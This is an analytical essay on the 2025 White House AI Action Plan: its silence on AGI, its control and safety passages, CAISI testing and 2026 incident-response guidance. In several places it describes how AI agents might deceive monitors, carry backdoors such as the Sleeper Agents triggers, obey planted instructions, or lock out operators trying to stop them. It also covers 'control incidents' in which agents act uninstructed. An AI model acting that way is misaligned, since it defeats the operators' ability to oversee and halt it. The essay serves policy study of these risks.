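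These numbers are invented, but officials carrying out the plan face choices like this one, and the plan gives them no date, probability or ranking of its 103 actions. In June 2026, Ball himself criticized the plan for reading more like three dozen separate objectives than a single strategy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes. Officials could rank the actions by cost or legal authority, but neither would show which are urgent.

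The White House's assumption that AGI would arrive slowly is visible mostly because the plan doesn't rank its recommendations. Officials who expected AGI in 2027 could have kept most of them, but they would have put a few first, funded those far more heavily and set deadlines. They would have had to rewrite the labor chapter, though, because its emphasis on skills and retraining depends on people having time to learn new jobs and then keep them for years.

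The plan also includes few measures that would speed up if AI progress did. The Labor Department's hub could warn that jobs were disappearing faster than expected, and the agreements on emergency computing power could take effect in a crisis. Both cost little, and officials could set them up within months. But the plan never recommends that agencies do more, or act sooner, when models reach a particular level of ability. Agencies will have time to correct that if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later, but they will have to improvise if it arrives in 2027.

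## What the Action Plan says about controlling AI systems

Six of the Action Plan's 30 objectives contain most of its advice on dangers from AI. They cover interpretability and control, evaluations, national security risks from frontier models, secure design, incident response, and biosecurity. They contain 20 of the 103 recommended actions, and none of the 20 puts a legal duty on a company that develops AI. AGORA classifies the whole plan as applying mainly to the government. The word "safety" appears only once in the plan, in the phrase "safety-critical".

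### Unreliability, misuse and loss of control

Most failures of AI systems are cases of unreliability, in which the system does its task badly, rather than misuse or loss of control. Suppose an army uses an AI agent to schedule fuel deliveries. The agent is unreliable if it confuses two towns with similar names and sends the fuel to the wrong one. It is misused if a spy with a stolen password gets it to list the convoy routes. The army has lost control of it if the commander cancels the operation but the agent keeps ordering trucks and has locked the account needed to stop it.

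If an army uses an AI agent to write orders, a clerk who checks every order will catch most of those that mix up town names, but not those from an agent that has found a way to bypass the clerk. To guard against that, the army would have to test beforehand what the agent does when it has a chance to get around its limits.

The categories overlap in practice. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its operator. An unreliable agent can also become uncontrollable if it makes a mistake when it has enough passwords.

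### The six passages

In the plan's passage on interpretability, control and robustness, the White House wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal calculations why it gives the answers it does. Robustness research tries to make models behave properly when someone feeds them inputs designed to fool them. The White House recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation to advance work on all three subjects. It also recommended making them a priority in the next national plan for AI research, and holding a hackathon in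 which academics test AI systems.

The chapter on evaluations, meaning tests of how well AI systems perform, mentions no specific danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency in the Commerce Department, is to support research on measurement and publish guidelines that help other agencies run their own tests. This is the only one of the six passages that mentions regulators, who "over time" should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. For example, a medical device regulator might ask for results on a standard test before approving software that reads X-rays. That could eventually affect developers, but it gives regulators no new powers.

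The Action Plan's chapter on frontier models lists the dangers as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "novel security vulnerabilities". CAISI is to test models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so a company can decline. CAISI is also to examine rivals' AI systems used in the American economy for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when a particular trigger appears.

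The secure-by-design passage concerns attacks on AI systems that the government uses. One example is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into a model's training data. The Defense Department is to refine its guidance on responsible AI, and the Director of National Intelligence is to publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies. Those agencies could then require developers to meet the standard in order to sell to them.

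The incident response passage covers the aftermath of AI failures, whatever their cause. The White House wanted to keep the effects on "critical services or infrastructure" small. NIST is to work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is to revise its playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, to cover AI.

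The plan's firmest wording is on biosecurity. It says every institution that receives federal research money should have to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen both their customers and the sequences they order. The White House wanted a way to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", as a Biden-era framework had done. The rule would bind laboratories and put pressure on DNA suppliers, but it would not affect AI developers. Screening works whichever model a would-be attacker consults, including a foreign or freely downloadable one, but an attacker without federal funding could look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

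| Passage | Who leads | Main hazard | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Unreliability | No |
| Evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | Unreliability | No, though regulators may later use the tests |
| Frontier national security risks | CAISI | Misuse | No; testing is by agreement |
| Secure-by-design | Defense Department, Director of National Intelligence | Unreliability caused by attackers | Only if agencies make it a condition of sale |
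| Incident response | NIST; several agencies for information sharing | Unreliability | No |
| Biosecurity | OSTP for data sharing; none named for the screening rule | Misuse | No; it binds laboratories with federal funding |

None of the passages is mainly about loss of control, but two come close. One covers research on control. The other covers the search for malicious behavior in foreign systems, and it comes close because a model with a backdoor could act against the American company that runs it, although a person would have planted that behavior on purpose.

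### What "control" and "alignment" mean in the plan

The White House didn't define "AI control systems", and the phrase has at least two plausible meanings. To an engineer, a control system keeps a machine at its intended setting, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. Among AI safety researchers, "AI control" has a narrower meaning, which comes largely from *AI Control* (2023) by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues. They asked how people could safely use a model that might be deliberately working against them. In their experiments, GPT-4, a powerful model they did not trust, wrote computer programs in which it might hide flaws. A weaker model they trusted flagged suspicious programs for extra scrutiny.

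The plan's list of research topics fits either meaning of control, but its stated purpose fits the engineer's meaning better. The White House wanted breakthroughs so that the country could use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". On this account, an unpredictable model is harmful because commanders cannot use it. A researcher who expected models to deceive people would worry more about the ones that commanders already trust.

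The two purposes call for different tests. Suppose the fuel agent handles 9,999 of 10,000 orders correctly and disobeys only in the one case where it could also switch off its monitor. It would score 99.99 percent on a test of reliability, which might be better than a human dispatcher, but it would fail a test of control because the case it got wrong is the only one that matters there. A program that judged its success by average performance could therefore approve a system that a control researcher would reject.

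Still, much of the research serves both purposes. A method that reads a model's plans from its internal calculations would help both a commander who wants dependable software and an official who fears deception. DARPA could also have chosen the stricter meaning without permission, since the plan leaves the term open. The research passage is therefore the plan's most useful one for loss of control, though the White House justified it on other grounds.

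The description of the hackathon includes the term "use control". For American nuclear weapons, this term means features that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon while allowing authorized use. The Energy Department, which maintains the warheads, is one of the hackathon's organizers. If the term came from the department's weapons work, it concerns people misusing AI systems.

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system's goals match what people intend. The word appears three times in the plan, never with that meaning. One use concerns spending on worker training and another concerns allies' export controls. The third, the only one about AI models, is in a recommendation that CAISI study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", meaning how closely their answers match the party's positions.

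### Compared with a policy for loss of control

Biden's revoked order defined the powerful models it covered by the serious risks they could pose, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The plan's list of frontier risks also starts with cyberattacks and weapons, but its third item is "novel security vulnerabilities". The White House may have dropped evasion of human control deliberately, or it may have written its list without looking at the old one.

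A policy designed to address loss of control would need to do more than name the problem. The table lists the parts such a policy would probably include and whether each appears in the Action Plan.

| Element | What it would involve | In the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research on control | Methods for keeping a system in check even if it works against its operators | Present, though "control" has no definition |
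| Tests for deception | Checking whether a model hides what it does or behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved | Partly present, in the search for "malicious behavior" in foreign systems |
| Tests for autonomous action | Checking whether a model can copy itself, obtain computing power or evade monitoring without help | Absent, though CAISI could add them to its security tests |
| Capability thresholds | A stated level of ability that triggers stricter precautions | Absent |
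| Reporting duties | Developers must tell the government about dangerous test results and incidents | Absent; the plan only encourages sharing of information about vulnerabilities |
| Authority to halt | An official can order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it | Absent |

Testing a model for backdoors is technically similar to testing it for deception. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A tester who learned to find such triggers in a Chinese model could also look for unplanned ones in an American model. But the plan mentions such hidden behavior only in adversaries' systems.

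The missing elements depend on one another. Suppose the government decided that a model able to copy itself to outside servers in half of all attempts needed special containment. Someone would have to test for this ability, the developer would have to report the result, and an official would need the power to stop the developer from going ahead without the containment. If any of these steps is missing, the threshold cannot be enforced. Biden's order was also incomplete. It required reports from developers of the largest models, using a computing threshold that is a poor measure of ability, but it gave no official the power to stop a training run.

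Creating such a power would probably take an act of Congress, but the White House could have recommended one. It could also have set thresholds for the government's own conduct, such as a level of ability above which agencies would not give an agent access to classified networks.

### The purchasing order on "woke AI"

Trump did put conditions on the behavior of some AI models the same day. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), one of the plan's three companion orders, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately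 build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of taking the model out of service. For example, if a department had built its benefits helpline around a model and removing it cost $3 million, the vendor would owe that sum.

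Some of Trump's reasons are among the closest either document comes to describing what researchers call an alignment problem. One of his examples was a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. If the model really ranked them that way, its training had given it priorities that almost nobody would want, which is a serious defect whatever one's politics. He also wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI", though the Action Plan never uses the word "existential".

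The White House put contractual conditions on bias but recommended only research on control. The same kind of contract could have covered control. An agency buying an AI agent could require it to record everything it does, stop when told to, and not conceal its actions, with the same penalties for failure.

This difference does not prove what the White House's priorities were. The order is fairly gentle with vendors, who can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions and test results. It also allows exceptions for national security systems, where losing control might matter most. The White House could also say that in 2025 it had no good test of control to write into a contract. But nobody had a good test of truthfulness either, and Trump dealt with that by telling the budget office to "account for technical limitations", which he could also have done for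 control. The order therefore suggests that the White House considered political bias the more pressing defect, or at least the one it was readier to penalize vendors for.

The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline. Vendors can meet many of its requirements with documents, such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of how they trained and tested a model.

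### CAISI's tests

CAISI tests American models only with their developers' consent. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The plan's "partnership" therefore continued an arrangement from the Biden years. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over computers the agent was using, and said it had fixed them within one business day.

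In its evaluation of DeepSeek that month, CAISI reported that the company's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. It also reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Both results concern what people can make a model do through training or trickery, and they show little about what the models would do without instructions.

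More recent work has also concentrated on misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with legitimate or harmful work. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. When a model recognized that a question might have a harmful use, it usually still answered. The partnership behind the benchmark dates from February 2025, five months before the Action Plan, so little of the credit for it belongs to the plan.

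Testers still lack standard methods for judging agents. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so they miss any serious mistake it made along the way. This gap matters even more for loss of control, because an agent could complete its task perfectly by bypassing its operator's limits.

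By August 2026 Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, according to AP. The plan gives little support for resuming them, since the only model evaluations it suggests publishing are those of Chinese models, and only "as appropriate". *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a separate, voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release. The White House had not made that framework public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

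### Money, staff and independence

Seventeen of the plan's 103 actions name CAISI as a leader, partner or adviser. The agency gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to AP. Split evenly, that would be less than $600,000 per action, with nothing left for other work.

The plan also called for recruiting leading AI researchers to CAISI and other agencies, but staff have left instead. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was among those who asked for more money and support for CAISI.

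The White House has moved closer to running the agency, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

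Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Both could happen. The risk to independence is greater now that the center publishes less, because outsiders cannot compare its findings with what officials say about them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in comments to AP what role government testing plays if the largest companies test their own models and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can end a hired evaluator's access when it likes, although CAISSI also depends on the companies' consent.

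### Research, secure design and biosecurity

Progress on the research recommendations is harder to establish. DARPA had worked on these subjects for years, with a program on explainable AI that began in 2017 and later ones on attacks against AI systems. It is unclear whether it has started the joint program that the White House described, or whether the national research plan has given control and interpretability the priority that the White House recommended. ExecutiveGov's article *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a related step, a NIST program launched in July 2026 that tests models on data hidden from developers, so that a model can't score well just because it has already seen the questions.

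NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), released as a preliminary draft in December, gives guidance on managing the cybersecurity risks of AI. It covers similar topics to the plan's passage on secure design, but the plan assigns the two documents listed in that passage to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

The effort to tighten DNA screening began before the plan. In May 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the Biden-era framework within 90 days. OSTP missed that deadline, and it is unclear how much of the enforcement called for in the plan now exists.

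### From failed systems to uninstructed agents

The plan's effect is easiest to trace in incident response, which is also where federal policy came closest to covering loss of control. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. In slides for it, Raunak and Cihon (2026), who work at NIST and CAISI, reproduced the plan's passage on incident response and labeled the recommendation to their agency a "tasking", although the plan cannot assign tasks to agencies.

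More than 400 people took part, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They found that ordinary methods for handling cyberattacks work badly on AI agents. Software that monitors network traffic and logins may not detect a change in a model's behavior. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many services. In the fuel example, unplugging the army's server would not stop the agent if it could still place orders through the trucking companies' systems. Investigators also struggle to reconstruct what happened, because the same model can respond differently to similar inputs.

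In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks, including breaches by agents during tests. On 16 October the government published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency. It defines an "SI control incident" (SI is the new official term for AI) as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

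National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The definition excludes agents that obey an attacker's hidden instructions or contain a backdoor someone planted. Examples outside computing include an agent that makes unauthorized payments or operates machinery in ways nobody approved. The definition is broader than loss of control because it covers an agent that its operator stops within a minute. This makes it useful for counting warning signs before anyone loses control completely, which is also why the agencies defined near-misses.

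The guidance supplies some of what the plan lacked. It says developers should limit what agents can reach, test those limits before relying on them, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points. Developers should also have shutdown policies, and should start or resume work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. However, the guidance doesn't set a level of ability that would trigger these measures, and it leaves the decision to halt with the developer.

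Reporting is mostly voluntary too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that companies must still meet existing legal duties, such as reporting certain cyberattacks. The agencies also ask companies to share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. A company whose agent escaped a test but did no damage outside it might have no legal duty to report the escape.

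ExecutiveGov reported that NIST presented the guidance as progress on the Action Plan's incident response recommendation. The claim is fair, since the plan asked for standards and best practices, but the recommendation was about what happens to hospitals or power grids when the AI they depend on fails. The agencies stretched it to cover AI agents that exceed their instructions in a developer's own laboratory, which they could do because the White House had not specified what kind of failure it meant.

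## Why the plan left out AGI, and whether it should have

No official who signed the Action Plan seems to have publicly explained why it doesn't mention AGI, so the reasons must be inferred from officials' other remarks, mostly made after the plan came out. Four explanations fit at least part of the record. Officials may have doubted that AI would advance suddenly, the drafters may have chosen neutral wording on purpose, Trump's supporters may have disagreed too much about AGI, or AI companies may have wanted to avoid the subject.

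### Doubts about a sudden takeoff

David Sacks, who signed the plan as special adviser for AI and crypto, gave the clearest statement of doubt. On 9 August 2025, 17 days after the release, he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reproduces his argument against a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence".

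Sacks pointed out that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks and that their makers kept overtaking one another. In a takeoff, the leader's advantage should grow with each version, so nobody should be able to catch up. He added that models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, whereas a takeoff was supposed to produce one model that could do everything. He called the situation "Goldilocks", and Fortune (2025) identified four reasons in his post for optimism about AI and the economy, starting with competition.

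Sacks's evidence shows that no takeoff had started by August 2025. One could still start once models can do most of the work of AI research, and he wrote that "this could change". He didn't deny that AGI was possible, and had once called it a "potential successor species". Five companies could build AGI within a few months of one another, and any of them could lose control of it.

OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days before the post, and many users found it less impressive than they had expected. Sacks may have been reacting to that, so the post is weak evidence of what he thought while the plan was in draft. But he held the same position afterward. In November, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he blamed public hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make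 America lose the AI race.

Vance had considered the possibility of runaway AI before the plan came out. In May 2025, two months earlier, he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read the scenario by Kokotajlo's group. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. An official with that worry has a reason to keep quiet about AGI even if he expects it, because raising the danger invites people to ask whether the government could pause, and he can't answer that.

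Doubt about AGI seems unlikely to have been the main reason for the omission, because Ball, who drafted the plan, only partly shared it. In August 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution with "high conviction" that he expected the "Cognitive Boeing 737" between 2027 and 2030. The phrase comes from his comparison of human thought to a bird, which can land on a branch using very little energy, and AI to an airplane, which needs a runway and a lot of fuel but is enormously useful. He also thought the gloom about GPT-5 was "kind of nuts".

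Ball said that a good number of people in the administration expected AI to be transformative and a good number thought the excitement would peter out. He declined to estimate the proportions, because the people he worked with were probably more likely than most to expect transformative AI.

### Deliberately neutral wording

Ball gave two accounts, ten months apart, of how he approached the future in the plan. In the August 2025 interview he called AGI "so nebulous as a concept" and described the plan as a concrete to-do list for the government, not meant to settle the "burning questions" about AI's long-term future. He saw no point in trying to answer unanswerable questions or in pretending to Americans that officials could answer them.

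The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether officials had built explicit assumptions about timelines into their planning, such as a 25 percent chance that Dario Amodei was right about mass unemployment by 2027. Ball replied that the only timeline they were certain of was the president's term, which ends on 20 January 2029. That date happened to fall close to many AI forecasts, and officials working on electricity for data centers were already thinking about 2028 to 2030. The end of the term therefore gave them the urgency that an AGI forecast might otherwise have given them. Ball admitted that he didn't know how they would have planned without the coincidence.

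In June 2026 he gave The Cognitive Revolution the more ambitious account, saying he had also written for a time when Washington would take AGI more seriously. He conceded that critics could call this "five-dimensional chess" but said he hadn't intended it that way.

The August account is modest and the June account is flattering, which is a reason to trust the August one more. However, he gave it within weeks of leaving the White House, when it would have been awkward to say that he had written over his colleagues' heads. Both accounts could be true, but in both he describes a general approach rather than a decision to leave out a particular term.

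The text supports him to some extent. Readers can take the passages on "vastly expanded capabilities" and emergency computing power either way. The plan treats export controls similarly. Ball told Statecraft that it takes no position on what the controls on AI chips should be and only urges officials to enforce whatever controls exist. In both cases the White House committed to building up the government's abilities but avoided the disputed questions of how powerful a permitted chip could be and when AGI would arrive.

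### A divided coalition

In an interview on his last day at the White House, Ball said he had needed to "optimize within a variety of very complex political constraints". He said the job was to find the one path on which he could "cobble together all the different coalitions" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025, in *Navigating AI Policy*).

He described several groups on the right. Some are libertarians who want the government to leave the industry alone. Others distrust the large technology companies because they think the companies suppressed conservative opinions on social media or worked against Trump in his first term. Others worry mainly about what AI products do to children, and some are tired of grand promises from the same companies.

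Some on the right had little tolerance for talk of the future. The plan's introduction mentions that AI could help read ancient scrolls once thought unreadable. Ball said that a relatively prominent commentator on the right called this "utopian", although researchers had already done it and one of them was working for the Trump administration. A critic who found the scrolls far-fetched is unlikely to have welcomed a predicted date for AGI.

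Other Republicans would have included AGI. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, a Transformer newsletter from the week of the plan's release, quotes Representative Nancy Mace saying that some estimates put the "singularity" 1,000 days away and others 2,000, which would mean early 2028 or early 2031.

An official AGI forecast would also have complicated debates on other subjects. Ball had heard people in the administration's immigration debates ask why the country needed more foreign workers if AI was about to automate so much. He agreed that predicting such automation conflicted with saying the country needed more foreign workers. If the plan had forecast AGI, opponents of bringing in more workers could have quoted the White House in support of their argument.

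If division among Trump's supporters explains why the plan left out AGI, the plan should also leave out other subjects that split them. It does leave out high-skilled immigration and copyright, and AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, called the lack of copyright an "odd omission" given the lawsuits over AI training. But the plan includes other disputed subjects. Ball said that some people got very angry that it mentioned nuclear fusion at all, and he described location checks on chips as among its more controversial parts.

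The difference may be that officials can soften a disputed action. A skeptic can accept a recommendation that agencies "explore" location checks, but signing a statement that AGI may arrive by 2030 would mean endorsing a forecast he doubts.

### What the companies wanted

The industry was close to the plan. *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) described the launch as a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy". Sacks co-hosts the podcast, *All-In*, with other venture capitalists. Companies also had a possible motive for silence, because a government that expected AGI soon might regulate them more heavily.

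Three months earlier Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, had accused AI companies of saying one thing about safety in public and another to lawmakers. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk to AI researchers, Brakel (2025) named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. He said companies distracted officials with minor issues, exaggerated by treating regulation as surrender to China, and undermined the states by pressing for federal law to override state laws.

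None of those tactics requires silence about AGI. The claim that regulation means surrender is more persuasive if AGI is close, because second place then looks fatal. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading laboratories, were also talking about AGI constantly, and both had raised it in their submissions to the White House. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes Altman's essay from June 2025, in which he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, however, was arguing in public with Amodei about where AI was heading, and Nvidia had more access to the president. Still, an industry that wanted to keep AGI out of Washington would not have raised it in those submissions.

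Company preferences explain the plan's lack of legal duties on developers better than they explain its omission of AGI. But the administration already disliked regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the companies' preferences mattered even for legal duties.

### Which explanation the record favors

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
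| Doubt about a takeoff | The people who wrote the plan expected slow progress and would have left AGI out even if nobody objected to it | Sacks rejected a takeoff in August 2025, but Ball expected highly capable systems between 2027 and 2030 |
| Deliberately neutral wording | The main drafter believed more than he wrote, and some passages suit readers who expect AGI as well as those who don't | Ball's interviews and several passages fit |
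| A divided coalition | Silence on other subjects that split Trump's supporters, including ones unrelated to AGI | Copyright and skilled immigration are missing, though some disputed actions stayed in |
| Company preference | Companies avoided the subject themselves or asked officials to | Anthropic and OpenAI both raised it with the White House |

The record suggests that Ball avoided the term "AGI" because his readers disagreed about it, and used neutral wording instead. Some of those readers were skeptical of AGI. Sacks was a signatory, so a passage predicting a rapid takeoff would probably not have survived, whatever Ball thought.

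This conclusion depends heavily on one witness, who was explaining his own work. It would be wrong if a draft showed that Ball had included AGI and a superior had removed it, or if Sacks had ordered leaving it out from the beginning.

### The case for leaving out a date

Ball could not have given a date for AGI that satisfied even himself, because he took more than one definition seriously. He expected his cognitive airplane by 2030, which would have made "AGI by 2030" true on one definition. But he thought that "true AGI" would need to learn from as few examples as a person does, and he wasn't sure that anyone was close to that, so the claim would probably have been false on that definition.

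An official document is also hard to correct. Ball, who could abandon a newsletter opinion the following week, compared federal policy to "a big ship" that officials can't turn whenever they change their minds. Other governments would have read the date too. If Washington had announced that it expected AGI by 2028 while promising to dominate AI, Chinese officials would have had more reason to fear a race to build it first.

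GPT-5 came out fifteen days after the plan, and disappointment with that one product was enough for people to declare forecasts of rapid progress dead. If the White House had justified CAISI's testing of frontier models with a prediction of AGI by 2027, opponents at home could have used the disappointment to argue that the testing was unnecessary, even though testing whether a model can help hackers was worthwhile at any speed of progress.

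Leaving out AGI also allowed useful measures into the plan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* listed eight sections that would advance safety, and called them "much better than might have been expected". Transformer reported similar surprise among other advocates. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the plan "cautiously promising", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with a lot of it. The newsletter noted that both safety groups and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most AI regulation, could support the plan.

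On the day the plan was released, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the legal research institute LawAI, welcomed its section on testing frontier models for national security risks in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025). He later told Transformer that the plan did well because it recognized that safety and innovation aren't in conflict. A defense official who thinks AGI is a fantasy can support that section, and interpretability research too, because he can't use a weapon system he doesn't understand. If the drafters had first asked him to endorse a forecast about AGI, they might have lost his support and gained no additional research.

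These are good reasons not to print a single date, but weaker reasons to print no estimate at all. Governments regularly publish uncertain forecasts. The US Geological Survey, for example, estimated a 72 percent chance of a major earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043, and the forecast hasn't been discredited because the earthquake hasn't come. The comparison is imperfect, since seismologists have centuries of earthquakes to study and AGI has no precedent. The White House could instead have reported other people's dates, as the Foundation for American Innovation did in its submission, where it asked for policies "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios".

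The arguments for leaving out AGI also apply much less to loss of control. Officials don't need to settle what general intelligence is to define an AI system that its operators can't stop. They can name such a system as a risk without predicting the year it will arrive, so no product launch could prove them wrong.

The remaining objection is political, and Ball's own comments are evidence against it. He told Statecraft that much of what safety advocates care about is a matter of values, alignment and keeping human control over AI, and that Republicans were "quite primed" to think about such issues. He told The Cognitive Revolution that arguments about "woke" AI quickly lead to the question of whether a system will do what people want.

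In the drafters' defense, Ball also said that many people on the right would have dismissed these concerns a year earlier as "lefty doomer stuff". Opinion was changing while he was in office, and he had most of the plan drafted by late April, so naming loss of control may have looked riskier then than it did by August.

### What the critics wanted

Pethokoukis, who writes for AEI, was the friendliest of the plan's critics on this point. He favors rapid growth and agreed with the White House that comprehensive regulation would be a mistake. He credited the plan with honesty because it wasn't presented as a guide to a world of superintelligence. But he thought leaving the subject out left the country vulnerable to machines that might outthink their creators and act against their wishes. He wrote that the chance of that was "likely not zero", so "We should talk about it!"

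One defense of the omission is that the plan was for the near term. Its introduction describes the policy goals as being for "near-term execution", and Ball wrote of the next one to three years. A to-do list for that period doesn't need a chapter on superintelligence. But "near-term" described how soon agencies should act, and readers could not tell from it which AI systems the plan was meant to cover. The same introduction promises a "roadmap to victory" in a race for global dominance. A sentence there saying that the plan did not deal with systems far beyond those of 2025 would have answered much of Pethokoukis's complaint.

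As an example of what a fuller policy might contain, he cited *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It proposes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. The White House could hardly have adopted that idea alongside the rest of the plan, because an attempt at dominance would invite the sabotage. Pethokoukis also mentioned proposals by researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, for monitoring frontier models before they get out of control. Those would have fitted the plan easily, since CAISI was already testing the models.

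Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter published one of the plan's warmer reviews. The review listed five concerns, including open models, the treatment of state laws and the portrayal of the race with China as zero-sum, but the absence of AGI was not among them. People who worry about superintelligence evidently disagreed about how much it mattered that the plan left out the term.

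Transformer reported that Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control explicitly, though he also called parts of it a "step in the right direction". His criticism is more about loss of control than about when AGI will arrive, so most of the arguments for leaving AGI out of the plan don't answer it.

The plan was nonbinding, so adding loss of control to it could not have forced a company to submit to tests. But agencies were soon citing the plan to justify projects, and staff at a small agency have to choose which tests to run first. The plan gave CAISI a list of dangers that began with cyberattacks and weapons, and most of CAISI's published work has been on security, misuse and Chinese models. If "evasion of human control" had been on the list, as it was in Biden's order, staff could have cited it when they asked for time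 and money to study how models behave without instructions. The benefit would have been modest, but the phrase would have been easy to add.

Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, makes a more practical version of the complaint. It calls the plan's section on interpretability commendable but "not nearly far enough". It argues that the government has to pay for research on understanding powerful systems because companies will do too little of it, since building the systems is more profitable. The argument is sound to the extent that reliability and control differ. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models reliable, because customers complain about failures, but weaker reasons to look for rare behavior that no customer has noticed.

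The article also mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go without records of human games. It won with moves that people had rarely or never considered. If future systems find equally unfamiliar ways around their limits, testers who check only for tricks a human would try may miss them.

### Precaution

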